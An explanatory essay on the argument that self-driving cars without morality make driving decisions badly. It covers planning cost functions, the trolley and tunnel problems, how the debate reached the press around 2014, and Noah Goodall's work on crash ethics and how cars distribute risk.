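# Moral decisions by self-driving cars, and the argument that machines without morality decide badly

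## What is the argument that a machine without morality drives badly?

A self-driving car's software does all the driving, at least within a set area and under set conditions. Besides steering and braking, the software settles many small questions that a human driver settles without much thought. When the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches in the other lane, it can stay behind the bicycle and delay its passenger, squeeze past and put the cyclist at more risk, or pull out wide, which puts the cyclist at less risk but moves some of the risk onto the passenger and the people in the van. On any single trip, probably nobody gets hurt whichever path the car takes, but over millions of trips a few people will, and the choice of path affects which people.

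Some engineers and philosophers worried early on about handing such choices to a machine, and around 2014 the worry became a public topic. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Some driving decisions are moral decisions.
2. Making them well requires morality.
3. Machines have no morality.
4. So machines make them badly.

The standard example for this argument is an unavoidable crash, where every manoeuvre still open to the car ends in a collision, so the software in effect determines what or whom the car hits. But the argument also applies to overtaking a cyclist, which is far more common.

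The argument's conclusion more or less follows if the premises are true and the words keep the same meanings throughout. But "morality" and "badly" each have several ordinary meanings, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing. Someone might agree that machines have no morality because they feel nothing, and also that good decisions require morality because a good driver notices what matters. The conclusion doesn't follow from these two claims, because "morality" refers to feeling in the first and to noticing what matters in the second.

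### How a car drives itself

Engineers sort driving automation by how much work is left for the human. SAE International, a standards body for the transport industry, published the usual scale in 2014 and has revised it since. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the human must watch the road constantly. A level 3 system monitors the road and signals the human to take over when it reaches its limits. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it needs no human on standby, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions. A level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and no company had built one by late 2025.

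Product names don't reliably indicate the level of automation. Tesla has sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" as a level 2 system, so the person behind the wheel is still the driver and is responsible for the driving. The argument about morality applies most clearly at level 4, where no human in the car shares the decision.

The level 4 cars that the public mostly meets are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported at the end of October that Waymo, part of Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next". Quartz (2026) had named 11 in July. The Chinese company Baidu had its Apollo Go service in 22 cities worldwide by late 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*, and all its operations in mainland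 China ran without a human driver.

The software in these cars runs in a loop that repeats many times a second, starting with data from sensors. Cameras supply images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The industry has long disagreed about whether a car needs all of these, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the need for several kinds of sensor first. The software uses the readings to build a model of the scene, which includes where the lane runs, which object is a bicycle and how fast it is moving. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says in Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI* that the system, like a human driver, also needs information about its own state, location and goals.

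The software then predicts where each nearby person or vehicle could be over the next few seconds, typically as several possible tracks with a probability on each. For example, a cyclist will probably keep going straight, but she might swerve around a drain cover.

Then the software chooses a path. A common method is to generate many candidate paths and score each one with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for whatever the designers want the car to avoid. The car follows the lowest-scoring path for a fraction of a second, and then the loop starts again.

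A toy version, with invented numbers, shows what this means for the cyclist. Suppose the formula has only three ingredients: the delay in seconds, how much the car crowds the cyclist, and how much it crowds the oncoming van, with crowding on a scale from 0 to 5. Each ingredient gets a weight, and the score is

cost = (weight × delay) + (weight × crowding the cyclist) + (weight × crowding the van).

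The last three columns give the total under three different sets of weights, in that order.

| Path | Delay | Crowding the cyclist | Crowding the van | Weights 1, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 2 | Weights 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | **5** | 12 |
| Pull out wide | 0 | 1 | 4 | **6** | 9 | 15 |

With the weights 1, 2, 1, the car pulls out wide. If the van counts for more and the cyclist for less, it squeezes past the bicycle. If crowding the cyclist and crowding the van each count three times as much as delay, it waits. Only the weights differ between the three cases; the road, the sensor readings and the predictions are the same. No instrument can measure what the weights should be, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of a passenger's time justify crowding a cyclist by a given amount. This is the simplest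 reason for thinking that some driving decisions are moral ones.

Real planning software is much messier than this, and in newer systems engineers don't set all the weights by hand. Developers use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting many internal values until the outputs fit a set of examples. They first used these mainly to recognise objects, then to predict movement, and increasingly to choose the path. In an "end-to-end" system, a single network handles every step from sensor readings to driving.

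The industry disagrees about how far to take this. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, criticised competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. He said that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car in traffic has no refresh button. This is a company's view of its rivals, and Waymo also relies on AI. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its cars as running on a very advanced AI system and safety as the principle behind how it engineers its models.

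Learning from data matters to the moral argument because it changes where the car's values are. The toy formula contains a number that trades the cyclist's safety against the passenger's time, but a learned system may have only a disposition to pass cyclists at a certain distance. The developers still shape that disposition through the driving they pick as examples and the results they reward in training. But they may not know exactly what trade-off resulted, and they may find out only by watching the car drive.

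### What "no morality" can mean

People who say a machine has no morality often mean that it has no inner life. A car doesn't dread hitting a child or feel guilty afterwards. This is probably the main reason people find the argument persuasive, since a human driver who felt nothing about running people over would be frightening to share a road with. But a lack of feelings or consciousness doesn't by itself determine how such a driver would behave in traffic.

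Another complaint is that machines cannot act for reasons. A woman who slows down near a school does so because children might run out. She can explain this to a passenger, weigh it against being late for work, and drop it as a reason if she remembers that it is a school holiday. A sceptic will say that a self-driving car slows down only because one path got a lower score than another, and that nothing in the car treated the children as a reason. On this view the car is not what philosophers call a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Having feelings would not be enough to make it one, since dogs have feelings and few people think they weigh moral reasons.

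People may also mean that a machine lacks moral judgment, the ability to see which considerations matter morally in a particular case and how much. For example, a driver may turn into a street and find a fire hose lying across it. Even if she has never met this situation or been taught about it, she can work out that somebody's life may depend on the water and that she should not drive over the hose. The worry is that software handles situations resembling the ones its developers planned for or trained it on, but fails to identify what matters morally in others. Unlike a claim about consciousness, this is a claim about competence, which comes in degrees and which engineers can test by giving the software unfamiliar situations and watching what the car does.

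The remaining meaning of "no morality" concerns who can be held responsible for harm, not what goes on inside the car. When a human driver kills someone, she has to explain herself to the police and perhaps to a court, and she has to live with what happened. When a robotaxi kills someone, there is a vehicle, a company, many engineers who each worked on a small part of it, and a passenger who wasn't driving. If a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly take the blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Legislators could narrow the gap without changing the car's code, for instance by making the company liable for every crash. A company can pay damages without feeling anything, so this meaning is also separate from the question of feelings.

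Anyone defending the argument has to use one of these meanings throughout, and the choice determines which premise is weak. If morality means feelings, it seems safe to say that today's driving software has none, but it is far from obvious that choosing a good path past a cyclist requires them. If morality means judgment, hardly anyone would deny that deciding well takes some grasp of what matters. But how much of that grasp a given car's software has is an empirical question, and it may have more next year. The argument is most persuasive when nobody says which meaning they are using, which is a reason to be a bit suspicious of it.

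### What "badly" can mean

A driving decision can be bad because more people get hurt or the injuries are worse. It can also be bad because of how someone made it, even if the results are fine.

Self-driving cars could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still make decisions badly. In an invented city, human drivers injure 100 people a year, 50 in the rich half and 50 in the poor half. A robotaxi company then replaces all the drivers, and injuries fall to 20 in the rich half and 40 in the poor half. The gap exists because the company's cost function makes the cars more careful on streets where residents are more likely to sue. The outcome is better for both halves than under human drivers, but most people would still say that something is wrong with how these cars choose, because the care a driver owes a pedestrian doesn't depend on how likely she is to hire a lawyer.

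The opposite case, in which a driver chooses in the right way but the result is worse, is common. A conscientious driver with slow reflexes keeps her speed down and gives cyclists all the room she can because she cares about them. One evening she hits a man in dark clothes whom a car with lidar would have detected in time.

The robotaxi company's fleet had a better outcome than the human drivers it replaced. Somebody could still object that the outcome isn't good, since with equal care everywhere the fleet might have had 20 injuries in each half. A claim that machines drive badly therefore needs a comparison, which people often leave out. Crash statistics can be used to compare outcomes, but not to tell whether a choice was made for a decent reason.

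The two meanings of "badly" correspond roughly to two families of moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, whatever the outcome. A deontologist can readily say that the company wrongs the residents of the poor half even though its cars injure fewer of them than human drivers did. The match is rough because a consequentialist can count unfairness as part of the outcome, and any sensible deontologist cares how many people are injured.

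The trolley problem is the best-known way of setting these theories against each other. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, in an essay on abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and whoever is on the track he takes will die. Most people think he should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages and can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, but most people are appalled by it. Foot argued that the cases differ because the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. The tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be killing one person to rescue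 others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name in a 1976 article, challenged this explanation. In one of her later versions, a bystander next to a switch must decide whether to pull it. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, while one who pulls the switch kills one person. Foot's principle seems to imply that the bystander should leave the switch alone, yet most people think it permissible to pull it. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. This would also kill one person and save five, but most people think it impermissible. One proposed difference is that the man on the footbridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the man on the side track just happens to be standing where it goes. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that difference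 justifies judging the two cases differently.

The tram case appeals to people thinking about self-driving cars because a car with failed brakes can stand in for the tram, and a programmer for the bystander. But it is less helpful to the argument about machines than it seems, because judging a machine's decision by what it chose requires some idea of the right choice. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 68% said they would pull the switch, 8% said they would not, and 24% held another view or could not answer. If people who have morality and study it for a living disagree about the simplest version, it is hard to fault a car just for choosing one side, so a critic would have to find fault with how the car made the choice.

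## How did the worry reach the public around 2014?

Philosophers and computer scientists were asking how to make a machine behave morally years before the public could ride in a self-driving car. They called their field machine ethics, and at first they were at least as interested in military robots and robots that remind patients to take their medicine as they were in cars.

### The specialists

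James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in the United States, gave the field some of its vocabulary in a 2006 article, "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics", which sorted machines into four kinds. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral effects, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, such as a cash machine that dispenses the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will. On this scale, a car that brakes for pedestrians is an implicit ethical agent.

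Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2009. Early in the book they asked how an automated system should steer a runaway train, so the trolley problem was part of machine ethics before researchers in the field discussed self-driving cars much. AIhub, a website about AI research, calls the book seminal and still divides the field into the book's three types of approach.

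Noah Goodall, a research scientist at a transport research centre in Virginia, raised the question with transport engineers in two papers published in 2014. "Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes" appeared in a journal for the profession, and "Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles" appeared in a technical volume on road vehicle automation. He argued that automated cars would sometimes crash even when all their equipment worked, that some of their choices before a crash would be moral ones, and that there was no obvious way to encode human morals in software. The car he had in mind estimates how likely each path is to end in a collision and how bad the collision would be, and it can be wrong about both.

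### From *The New Yorker* to *Popular Science*

General readers had seen a simpler version of the worry before either paper came out. In November 2012 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published an essay called "Moral Machines" on the website of *The New Yorker*. He imagined a self-driving car crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. The car has milliseconds to either swerve and risk its owner's life or keep going and risk the children's.

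Marcus expected that within two or three decades machines would drive so much more safely than people that it would be immoral to drive yourself. He thought cars that capable would need some kind of ethics.

The example changed as other people passed it on. On the technology forum Slashdot, a post by the user nicholast, *How Do We Program Moral Machines?*, reduced it to whether a car about to hit a bus should veer off a bridge, and drew 604 comments. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, in *Moral code*, replaced the bus with three schoolchildren who end up in the road after a scuffle on the walkway. Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* reports an early objection from John Pavlus, who replied in *MIT Technology Review* that the real problems would be practical ones of product and interface design, which designers, lawyers and consumers would settle rather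 than philosophers.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, was the most persistent writer on the subject. His July 2013 Wired article, *The Ethics Of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, described a test ride in Google's car, which repeatedly prompted its human driver to take over because it wasn't designed to merge lanes. That October he published *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* in *The Atlantic*.

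The *Atlantic* essay begins with a small tree branch sticking out over the road. If nothing is coming the other way, a human driver drifts across the centre line to avoid it. An automated car might obey the ban on crossing a double yellow line, stop abruptly, and cause the human drivers behind it to crash. The example raises a worry about moral judgment in an everyday situation where nobody has to choose a victim. Lin introduced the trolley problem only after this example. He anticipated the objection that such cases almost never happen, and replied that programmers still have to tell the car what to do across the whole range of foreseeable situations. He added that people may forgive a human driver for a bad swerve made on instinct, whereas programmers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility. Much of the rest of the essay is about insurance, hacking, and drivers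 who might cut in front of a robot car because they know it will brake.

On 31 March 2014 the online magazine Aeon published Tom Chatfield's *Automated ethics*. Chatfield, a British writer, first made the case for the technology. Google had announced 300,000 accident-free test miles by August 2012, while human drivers were killing more than a million people a year worldwide. He then asked whether readers would want a car that risked their own lives by swerving to save a busload of schoolchildren skidding across the road.

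Chatfield then turned to the trolley problem. He thought that if a computer program drove Philippa Foot's runaway tram, people would tell it to kill one man rather than five, and might prefer it to a human driver who could panic. But the same program would not distinguish between switching tracks and pushing the large man off the footbridge. He suggested that this disturbs people partly because "the right algorithm can itself be an ethically superior entity to us".

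Other people had rewritten his example within two days. In *The trolley problem and self-driving cars*, the blogger Eugene Wei imagined a mother and child stepping out from between parked cars, where the car could miss them only by making a fatal drop off a bridge. *The Ethics of Driverless Cars* (2014), on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, asked whether readers would buy a car that would drive them off a cliff to save several pedestrians.

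Lin returned to *Wired* in early May with "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You". He opened with a car that must hit either a Volvo SUV or a Mini Cooper. The Volvo would protect its occupants better, so a car programmed to minimise harm would aim for it, which seems unfair to people who bought a Volvo to be safe. Lin compared such a program to a weapon's targeting software. He also used an example about motorcycle helmets and noted that Goodall had discussed it too, so the engineers' and magazines' discussions overlapped at this point.

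Later that month Erik Sofge discussed Lin's article in Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder*. He opened with a front tyre bursting on the reader's self-driving SUV. The SUV could veer left into a small oncoming car with two people in it, but it steers right and goes over a cliff because two people outnumber one. Sofge called this "roughly speaking" Lin's problem, although Lin's opening case was about which of two other vehicles to hit. He also told readers that real self-driving cars were still at the level of a student driver and could not recognise a motorist waving them through a junction.

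On 13 May the user juv3nal posted *The Mathematics of Murder* (2014) to the discussion site MetaFilter, where it received 158 comments. Several readers objected to it. One called it "the Trolley Problem of Clickbait". Another pointed out that a vehicle that has lost control cannot deliberately steer itself off a cliff. A third thought a properly designed car would slow down as soon as anything looked doubtful, and so would never face the dilemma.

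### The tunnel and the reader poll

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, supplied a version called the tunnel problem, which became a standard example. A self-driving car with one passenger is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child tries to run across the road, trips, and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

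Millar set out the case for a wider audience in *An ethical dilemma*, published on the robotics website Robohub on 11 June 2014. He remarked that many major media outlets had recently featured unavoidable crashes, but that surprisingly few people had discussed who should decide what the car does. He argued, by analogy with medical consent, that the person in the car should often make the choice in such cases.

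Robohub and the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies the design and regulation of robots, put the tunnel problem to the site's readers. They published the results on 23 June in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014):

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What should the car do? | Go straight and kill the child 64%; swerve and kill the passenger 36% |
| How hard was that to answer? | Easy 48%; moderately difficult 28%; difficult 24% |
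| Who should decide? | Passenger 44%; lawmakers 33%; manufacturers or designers 12% |

The organisers had expected most people to find the question hard, but 51% of those who chose to swerve and 47% of those who chose to go straight called it easy.

The poll is weak evidence of what the public at large thought. The respondents were 93 men and 20 women who had come across it on a robotics website and chosen to answer. Even a random sample of 113 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was far from random. Still, it is an early sign that people disagree about the tunnel and that few wanted the manufacturer to decide.

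The articles and polls also drew on each other. In July Robohub reported on a second reader poll, which used the cases from Lin's May article. In August Lin cited some of the site's polls in another *Wired* piece, *Here's a terrible idea* (2014), where he attacked the proposal to let owners choose their car's ethics settings. He opened with a new variant in which the human driver aims at five people, and the car takes over the steering, swerves, and kills one person instead.

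### Why 2014?

By then the cars had begun to look like real products. On 27 May 2014 Google showed a small two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Its earlier test cars had been ordinary models with a person at the wheel, so it was natural to assume that the person would deal with emergencies, but nobody in the new car could do that.

States had also begun to regulate self-driving cars. Nevada passed the first US state law on them in 2011. California, where Google did much of its testing, adopted its testing rules in May 2014, and they took effect that September.

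Marcus, Chatfield, Lin and Sofge had all published before Google showed its prototype, so the prototype can't have started the discussion, but it may well have helped it spread. Three weeks after the unveiling, the economist Chris Blattman (2014) titled a blog post *Under what circumstances would your Google-driven car choose to kill you?*, and the British doctor and writer Ben Goldacre soon asked on Twitter whether Google's cars would sometimes choose to kill their passengers.

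People were also worrying about autonomous weapons. A coalition of campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and governments held their first United Nations meeting on such weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Some experts discussed both weapons and self-driving cars. Popular Science's article turns halfway through from the cliff scenario to a military robot that shoots a group of soldiers. Lin was its source on both, and he had spoken to the Pentagon's research agency about such weapons.

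Well-known scientists were also warning about AI in general. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. They were worried about machines far more capable than any car, but their warning probably made editors more willing to run a story about a machine that kills its owner.

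### What changed on the way

Unlike Goodall's cars, which estimate risks, the car in Sofge's opening only counts people, and Sofge commented that "the math couldn't be simpler". Much of the simplification comes from the trolley problem itself. In a later paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall noted that writers who adapted the problem to cars put some kind of barrier along the road so that the car cannot pull onto the shoulder. The barriers are meant to remove the options a real driver would try first.

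The person at risk changed too. Lin's Volvo and Mini belong to strangers, while in most of the popular versions the car sacrifices its own passenger. That version is easier to put in a headline because any reader can imagine buying the car. The headlines on Millar's article for general readers left out his question about who should decide. The Conversation ran the article as *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?*, and another site reprinted it in August as *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child's life?* (2014). In the text, he still argued that designers should not pick the victims. A year later, Techdirt's *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You If It Means Saving A Dozen Other Lives?* (2015) used much the same formula.

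I think the most important change, though, is in what the machine is supposed to be lacking.

Goodall worried that software might fail to capture human morals. The car that goes over the cliff does follow a moral rule, which is to save the greater number. The scenario is frightening because the rule sacrifices the person who bought the car. Sofge defended that rule as the only viable option, and Chatfield took seriously the idea that an algorithm could be morally better than its owner. Neither argued that machines choose badly because they have no morality. Readers could easily draw that conclusion anyway, since a car that calculates that its passenger should die seems heartless.

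Lin came closer to the argument in a 2015 book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*. He wrote that some driving decisions seem to require a sense of ethics, which is notoriously difficult to reduce to algorithms. His claims roughly match the argument's first two steps and a weaker form of the third, because something that is difficult to program may still be possible.

Maya Indira Ganesh has studied how the trolley problem came to stand for the ethics of autonomous driving. In *Auto-Correct*, she argues that the thought experiment makes it seem that ethical decisions can be automated and driven by data, when they could remain a human and social practice.

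### How big did the topic become?

The best count of early coverage is in *Who cares about AVs?* (Lesteven and Thébert, 2022), which collected 2,236 articles on self-driving vehicles published by six French national newspapers between January 2012 and November 2017. Coverage grew slowly at first and faster from 2015. The newspapers ran almost 1,000 articles in 2017, three times as many as in 2015 and fifty times as many as in 2012, which implies only about 20 in the year of Marcus's essay. The study links the jump to carmakers unveiling prototypes and finds that companies and their products dominated the coverage.

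This count covers articles about the vehicles in one country and doesn't show how many were about ethics. No well-known study measures press coverage of the ethical question between 2012 and 2015, or how often people searched for it. The case for 2014 as the turning point therefore rests on the dates of the articles and on evidence such as comment threads and reader polls. The dilemma also did not take over reporting on self-driving cars in the long run. *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026) examined 2,921 articles from EU media in 2024 and 2025. The main topics it lists are Tesla's robotaxi plans, regulation, and the expansion of companies such as Waymo and Uber.

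By 2015 the subject had entered teaching and research. *Google It* (2015), a paper in the journal *Teaching Ethics*, proposed that lecturers replace the trolley in the trolley problem with Google's car to engage their students. In August, Stanford's business school presented a new case study on the history of car safety, and one of the professors behind it called driverless cars a great example of the trolley problem (Stanford GSB, 2015).

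In July the journal *Nature* ran a feature called "The robot's dilemma", which covered medical and military robots as well as cars. It described a panel on driverless cars in Washington where the discussion had turned to what the cars would do in a crisis. It also described research projects on ethical machines funded by the US Navy and the British government. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, told the journal that five years earlier he would have said nobody could make an ethical robot, but that he no longer thought it was "such a crazy idea".

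## Does driving involve moral decisions at all?

The argument's first step is that some driving decisions are moral. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) gave reasons to think that no sensors or software could prevent every crash. Those reasons count against an engineer who might object that a good enough car will never crash, so its software will never have to decide who gets hurt.

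### Why a perfect car still crashes

Goodall borrowed the idea of an inevitable collision state from robotics. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama had defined it as a state in which a robot will eventually hit something whatever path it takes next. For example, a car doing 50 km/h five metres from a wall needs about twelve metres to stop, so if it has no room to swerve, it is already in an inevitable collision state. A robot that could foresee every movement around it could check each planned path and reject any that led into such a state.

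Nobody can foresee every movement on a public road. A car at 100 km/h takes about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry about eight, as Goodall noted in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), and other people can do a lot in that time. The software can only estimate what they will probably do and keep the chance of a collision low. Insisting on certainty would make the car more dangerous. For example, some drivers approach a queue of stopped cars at speed and swing into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, this looks the same as an imminent rear-end crash, so a car that tried to escape every time would often take evasive action unnecessarily.

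In Goodall's plainest case, a self-driving car is waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on all sides when a distracted lorry driver comes up from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car can manoeuvre only to soften the impact, not to avoid it. Taking human drivers off the road would prevent this crash, but animals, pedestrians and cyclists would remain. About 256,000 crashes in the United States in 2000 involved wildlife.

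So crashes will happen, but the boxed-in car has very little choice about how it crashes. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a similar car that can avoid the collision. It has stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it, the next lane is free, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles per hour. The car can protect its passenger by moving into the free lane, but the other driver may then continue through the crossing and hit the pedestrian. If the car stays where it is, the collision will endanger its passenger, but being hit inside a modern car is far safer than being hit outside one.

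Someone now has to decide how much risk a passenger should bear for a stranger. Goodall noted that a car built to minimise total harm would stay put even if the impact left its passenger paralysed, because the pedestrian's death would be worse. He expected most people to find that unacceptable, especially since the passenger has done nothing wrong.

### Scoring a crash

Goodall gave a simple formula for comparing the paths open to a car:

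f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x|X)

X is the set of possible outcomes if the car takes a particular path, and x is one of them, such as a low-speed head-on collision. P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path. The function s(x) gives the outcome's severity as a single number, covering death, injury and property damage. The software multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the results, as shown by the Σ. The formula is a cost function that counts only expected harm.

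He applied it to a version of Gary Marcus's bridge scenario. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its passenger. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus swings back into its own lane. If the bus doesn't, the vehicles collide at their corners, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal crash.

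Goodall gave no numbers, so the ones in this table are invented. They assume a 10% chance that the bus swings back, in which case nobody is hurt.

| Path | Chance of a crash | Harm to the car's passenger | Harm to people on the bus | Score with equal weights | Score if harm on the bus counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 100% | 60 | 0 | 60 | **60** |
| Hit the bus head-on | 100% | 15 | 25 | **40** | 65 |
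| Squeeze past | 90% | 40 | 30 | 63 | 90 |

With equal weights, squeezing past scores 0.9 × 70 = 63 and the head-on crash scores 40, so the car hits the bus. Suppose the designers count harm to the people on the bus double, perhaps because those people never agreed to share the road with a self-driving car. The head-on crash then scores 65 and squeezing past 90, so the car leaves the bridge. The speeds, road width and probabilities have not changed.

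People could also disagree about the probabilities. With equal weights, squeezing past would be the best path if the chance of a crash were below about 57%. Crash records and better sensors could in principle settle that disagreement, but they couldn't show whether harm on the bus should count double. Goodall similarly called the outcomes and probabilities the most technically complex part of the calculation, and s the most morally difficult. He also asked whether it should matter how many passengers the bus has, or whether they are children. Counting everyone equally is also a moral position, though probably a more popular one.

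The first step of the argument requires only that some of the decisions are moral, not that the car makes them. A sceptic may be right that the car decides nothing here, since its designers made the choice months or years earlier, but that doesn't contradict this step.

### How minimising damage can be unfair

Goodall thought that telling a car to do as little damage as possible would lead to choices that many people consider reprehensible, though it is the obvious way to avoid arguing about ethics. If the software measures damage by repair bills, it will steer toward the cheaper of two cars. If it measures injuries, it will steer toward the car with the better safety rating, like the Volvo in Patrick Lin's article.

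The same thing happens with two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose a collision would kill the rider with the helmet 20% of the time and the other rider 40% of the time (these numbers are invented too). A car that has to hit one of them and minimises expected deaths will always hit the one with the helmet, so riders become targets because they took safety precautions.

Like clothing and vehicles, a person's sex, age and sobriety help predict whether they will survive a crash. Goodall cited the safety researcher Leonard Evans's analysis of US crash data, which compared drivers in collisions between identical cars. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could estimate these traits from people's faces, and that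 minimised deaths, would therefore hit young, male or sober people in preference to others.

One remedy, which Goodall raised in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, is to leave facts such as helmets out of the calculation. But this leads to more deaths. With the invented numbers above, a car that ignores helmets and picks a rider at random kills somebody 30% of the time instead of 20%. Whether fairness justifies the extra deaths is another moral question. People who care only about outcomes also have some reason to leave helmets out, since riders who heard that cars aim for helmets might stop wearing them.

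### Small risks on ordinary roads

Critics of these examples say such clear-cut crashes rarely happen. Goodall's argument doesn't depend on them, because he held that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Drivers transfer risk whenever they speed, or cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, even if they never think of it as a moral decision.

This standard makes the argument's first step easy to accept, maybe too easy. Backing out of a garage puts passers-by at a little risk, so it also counts as a moral decision. But people can do it well while thinking about something else, and the more such decisions count as moral, the harder it is to believe the argument's second step, that making moral decisions well requires morality.

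Still, some everyday choices involve a real conflict between people. On a street lined with parked cars, a child might step out between two of them. If a self-driving car takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it stops in about 6 metres from 30 km/h and about 15 metres from 50 km/h. If the child appears 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits her at a little over 30 km/h. Driving past 100 metres of parked cars at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds about five seconds to the passenger's trip.

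Goodall's risk-management paper quotes official US figures for weighing travel time against safety. In 2015 the Department of Transportation recommended valuing an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30 and preventing a death at $9.4 million. At those rates five seconds are worth just under two cents, so slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in about 500 million trips past the parked cars.

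Goodall warned against using such figures for everything. They are meant for small risks spread over many people, and don't entitle someone to kill a person by paying $9.4 million. He suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This would change his earlier formula, in which a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people counts the same as one certain death.

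Google's engineers had already written down numbers of this kind. The same paper describes a patent example in which a car is stuck behind a lorry and can't see the traffic light. Moving over would give it a better view but add small risks. In the example, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and being hit from behind 10,000, but being hit from behind adds more to the total risk because it is thirty times as likely. Goodall cautioned that the figures are only illustrations and that Google may never have used such a system.

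He was more critical of another Google patent, about where a car should drive within its lane. Dolgov and Urmson (2014) explain in *Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* that the middle of the lane isn't always the safest place. Their system works out when the car will be alongside each nearby object and how much space to leave, and gives some objects more weight than others. If there is a lorry on one side and a small car on the other, the self-driving car moves towards the small car.

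Goodall objected that this transfers risk to people in small cars without their consent. He presumed the reason was that hitting a small car would do less harm, but the patent's stated reason is that trucks "may tend to wobble". That makes the rule look less like a judgment about whose injuries matter, though the people in the small car still end up with less space. In a magazine article, *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) granted that most human drivers probably do the same. He argued that one driver's habit hardly matters, but the same habit in every self-driving car could have substantial consequences.

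Under the patent, the car also gives motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians more space because a collision would hurt them more. The gap to a pedestrian can be a hard constraint, which the car must never break, while the gap to a guard rail or a small car can be a soft one, which the car may shrink when space is short. This resembles the difference between a duty and a consideration to be weighed. Google applied for an earlier patent in the same family, Dolgov and Urmson's *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (2013), on 30 October 2012. That was four weeks before Marcus published his essay, so engineers were working on how cars should share out space before the public debate began.

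The reasoning about vulnerability leads to a milder version of the helmet problem. Goodall pointed out in the magazine article that a car programmed to value every life equally would leave more room for a motorcyclist without a helmet than for one in full protective gear. He called this unfair to the careful rider. The complaint seems weaker here than in the crash case, since nobody is aiming at the careful rider, and most people approve of drivers who give children extra room. But children can't help being fragile, while the rider chose not to wear a helmet. A designer who sets the gap has to decide whether that choice should affect it.

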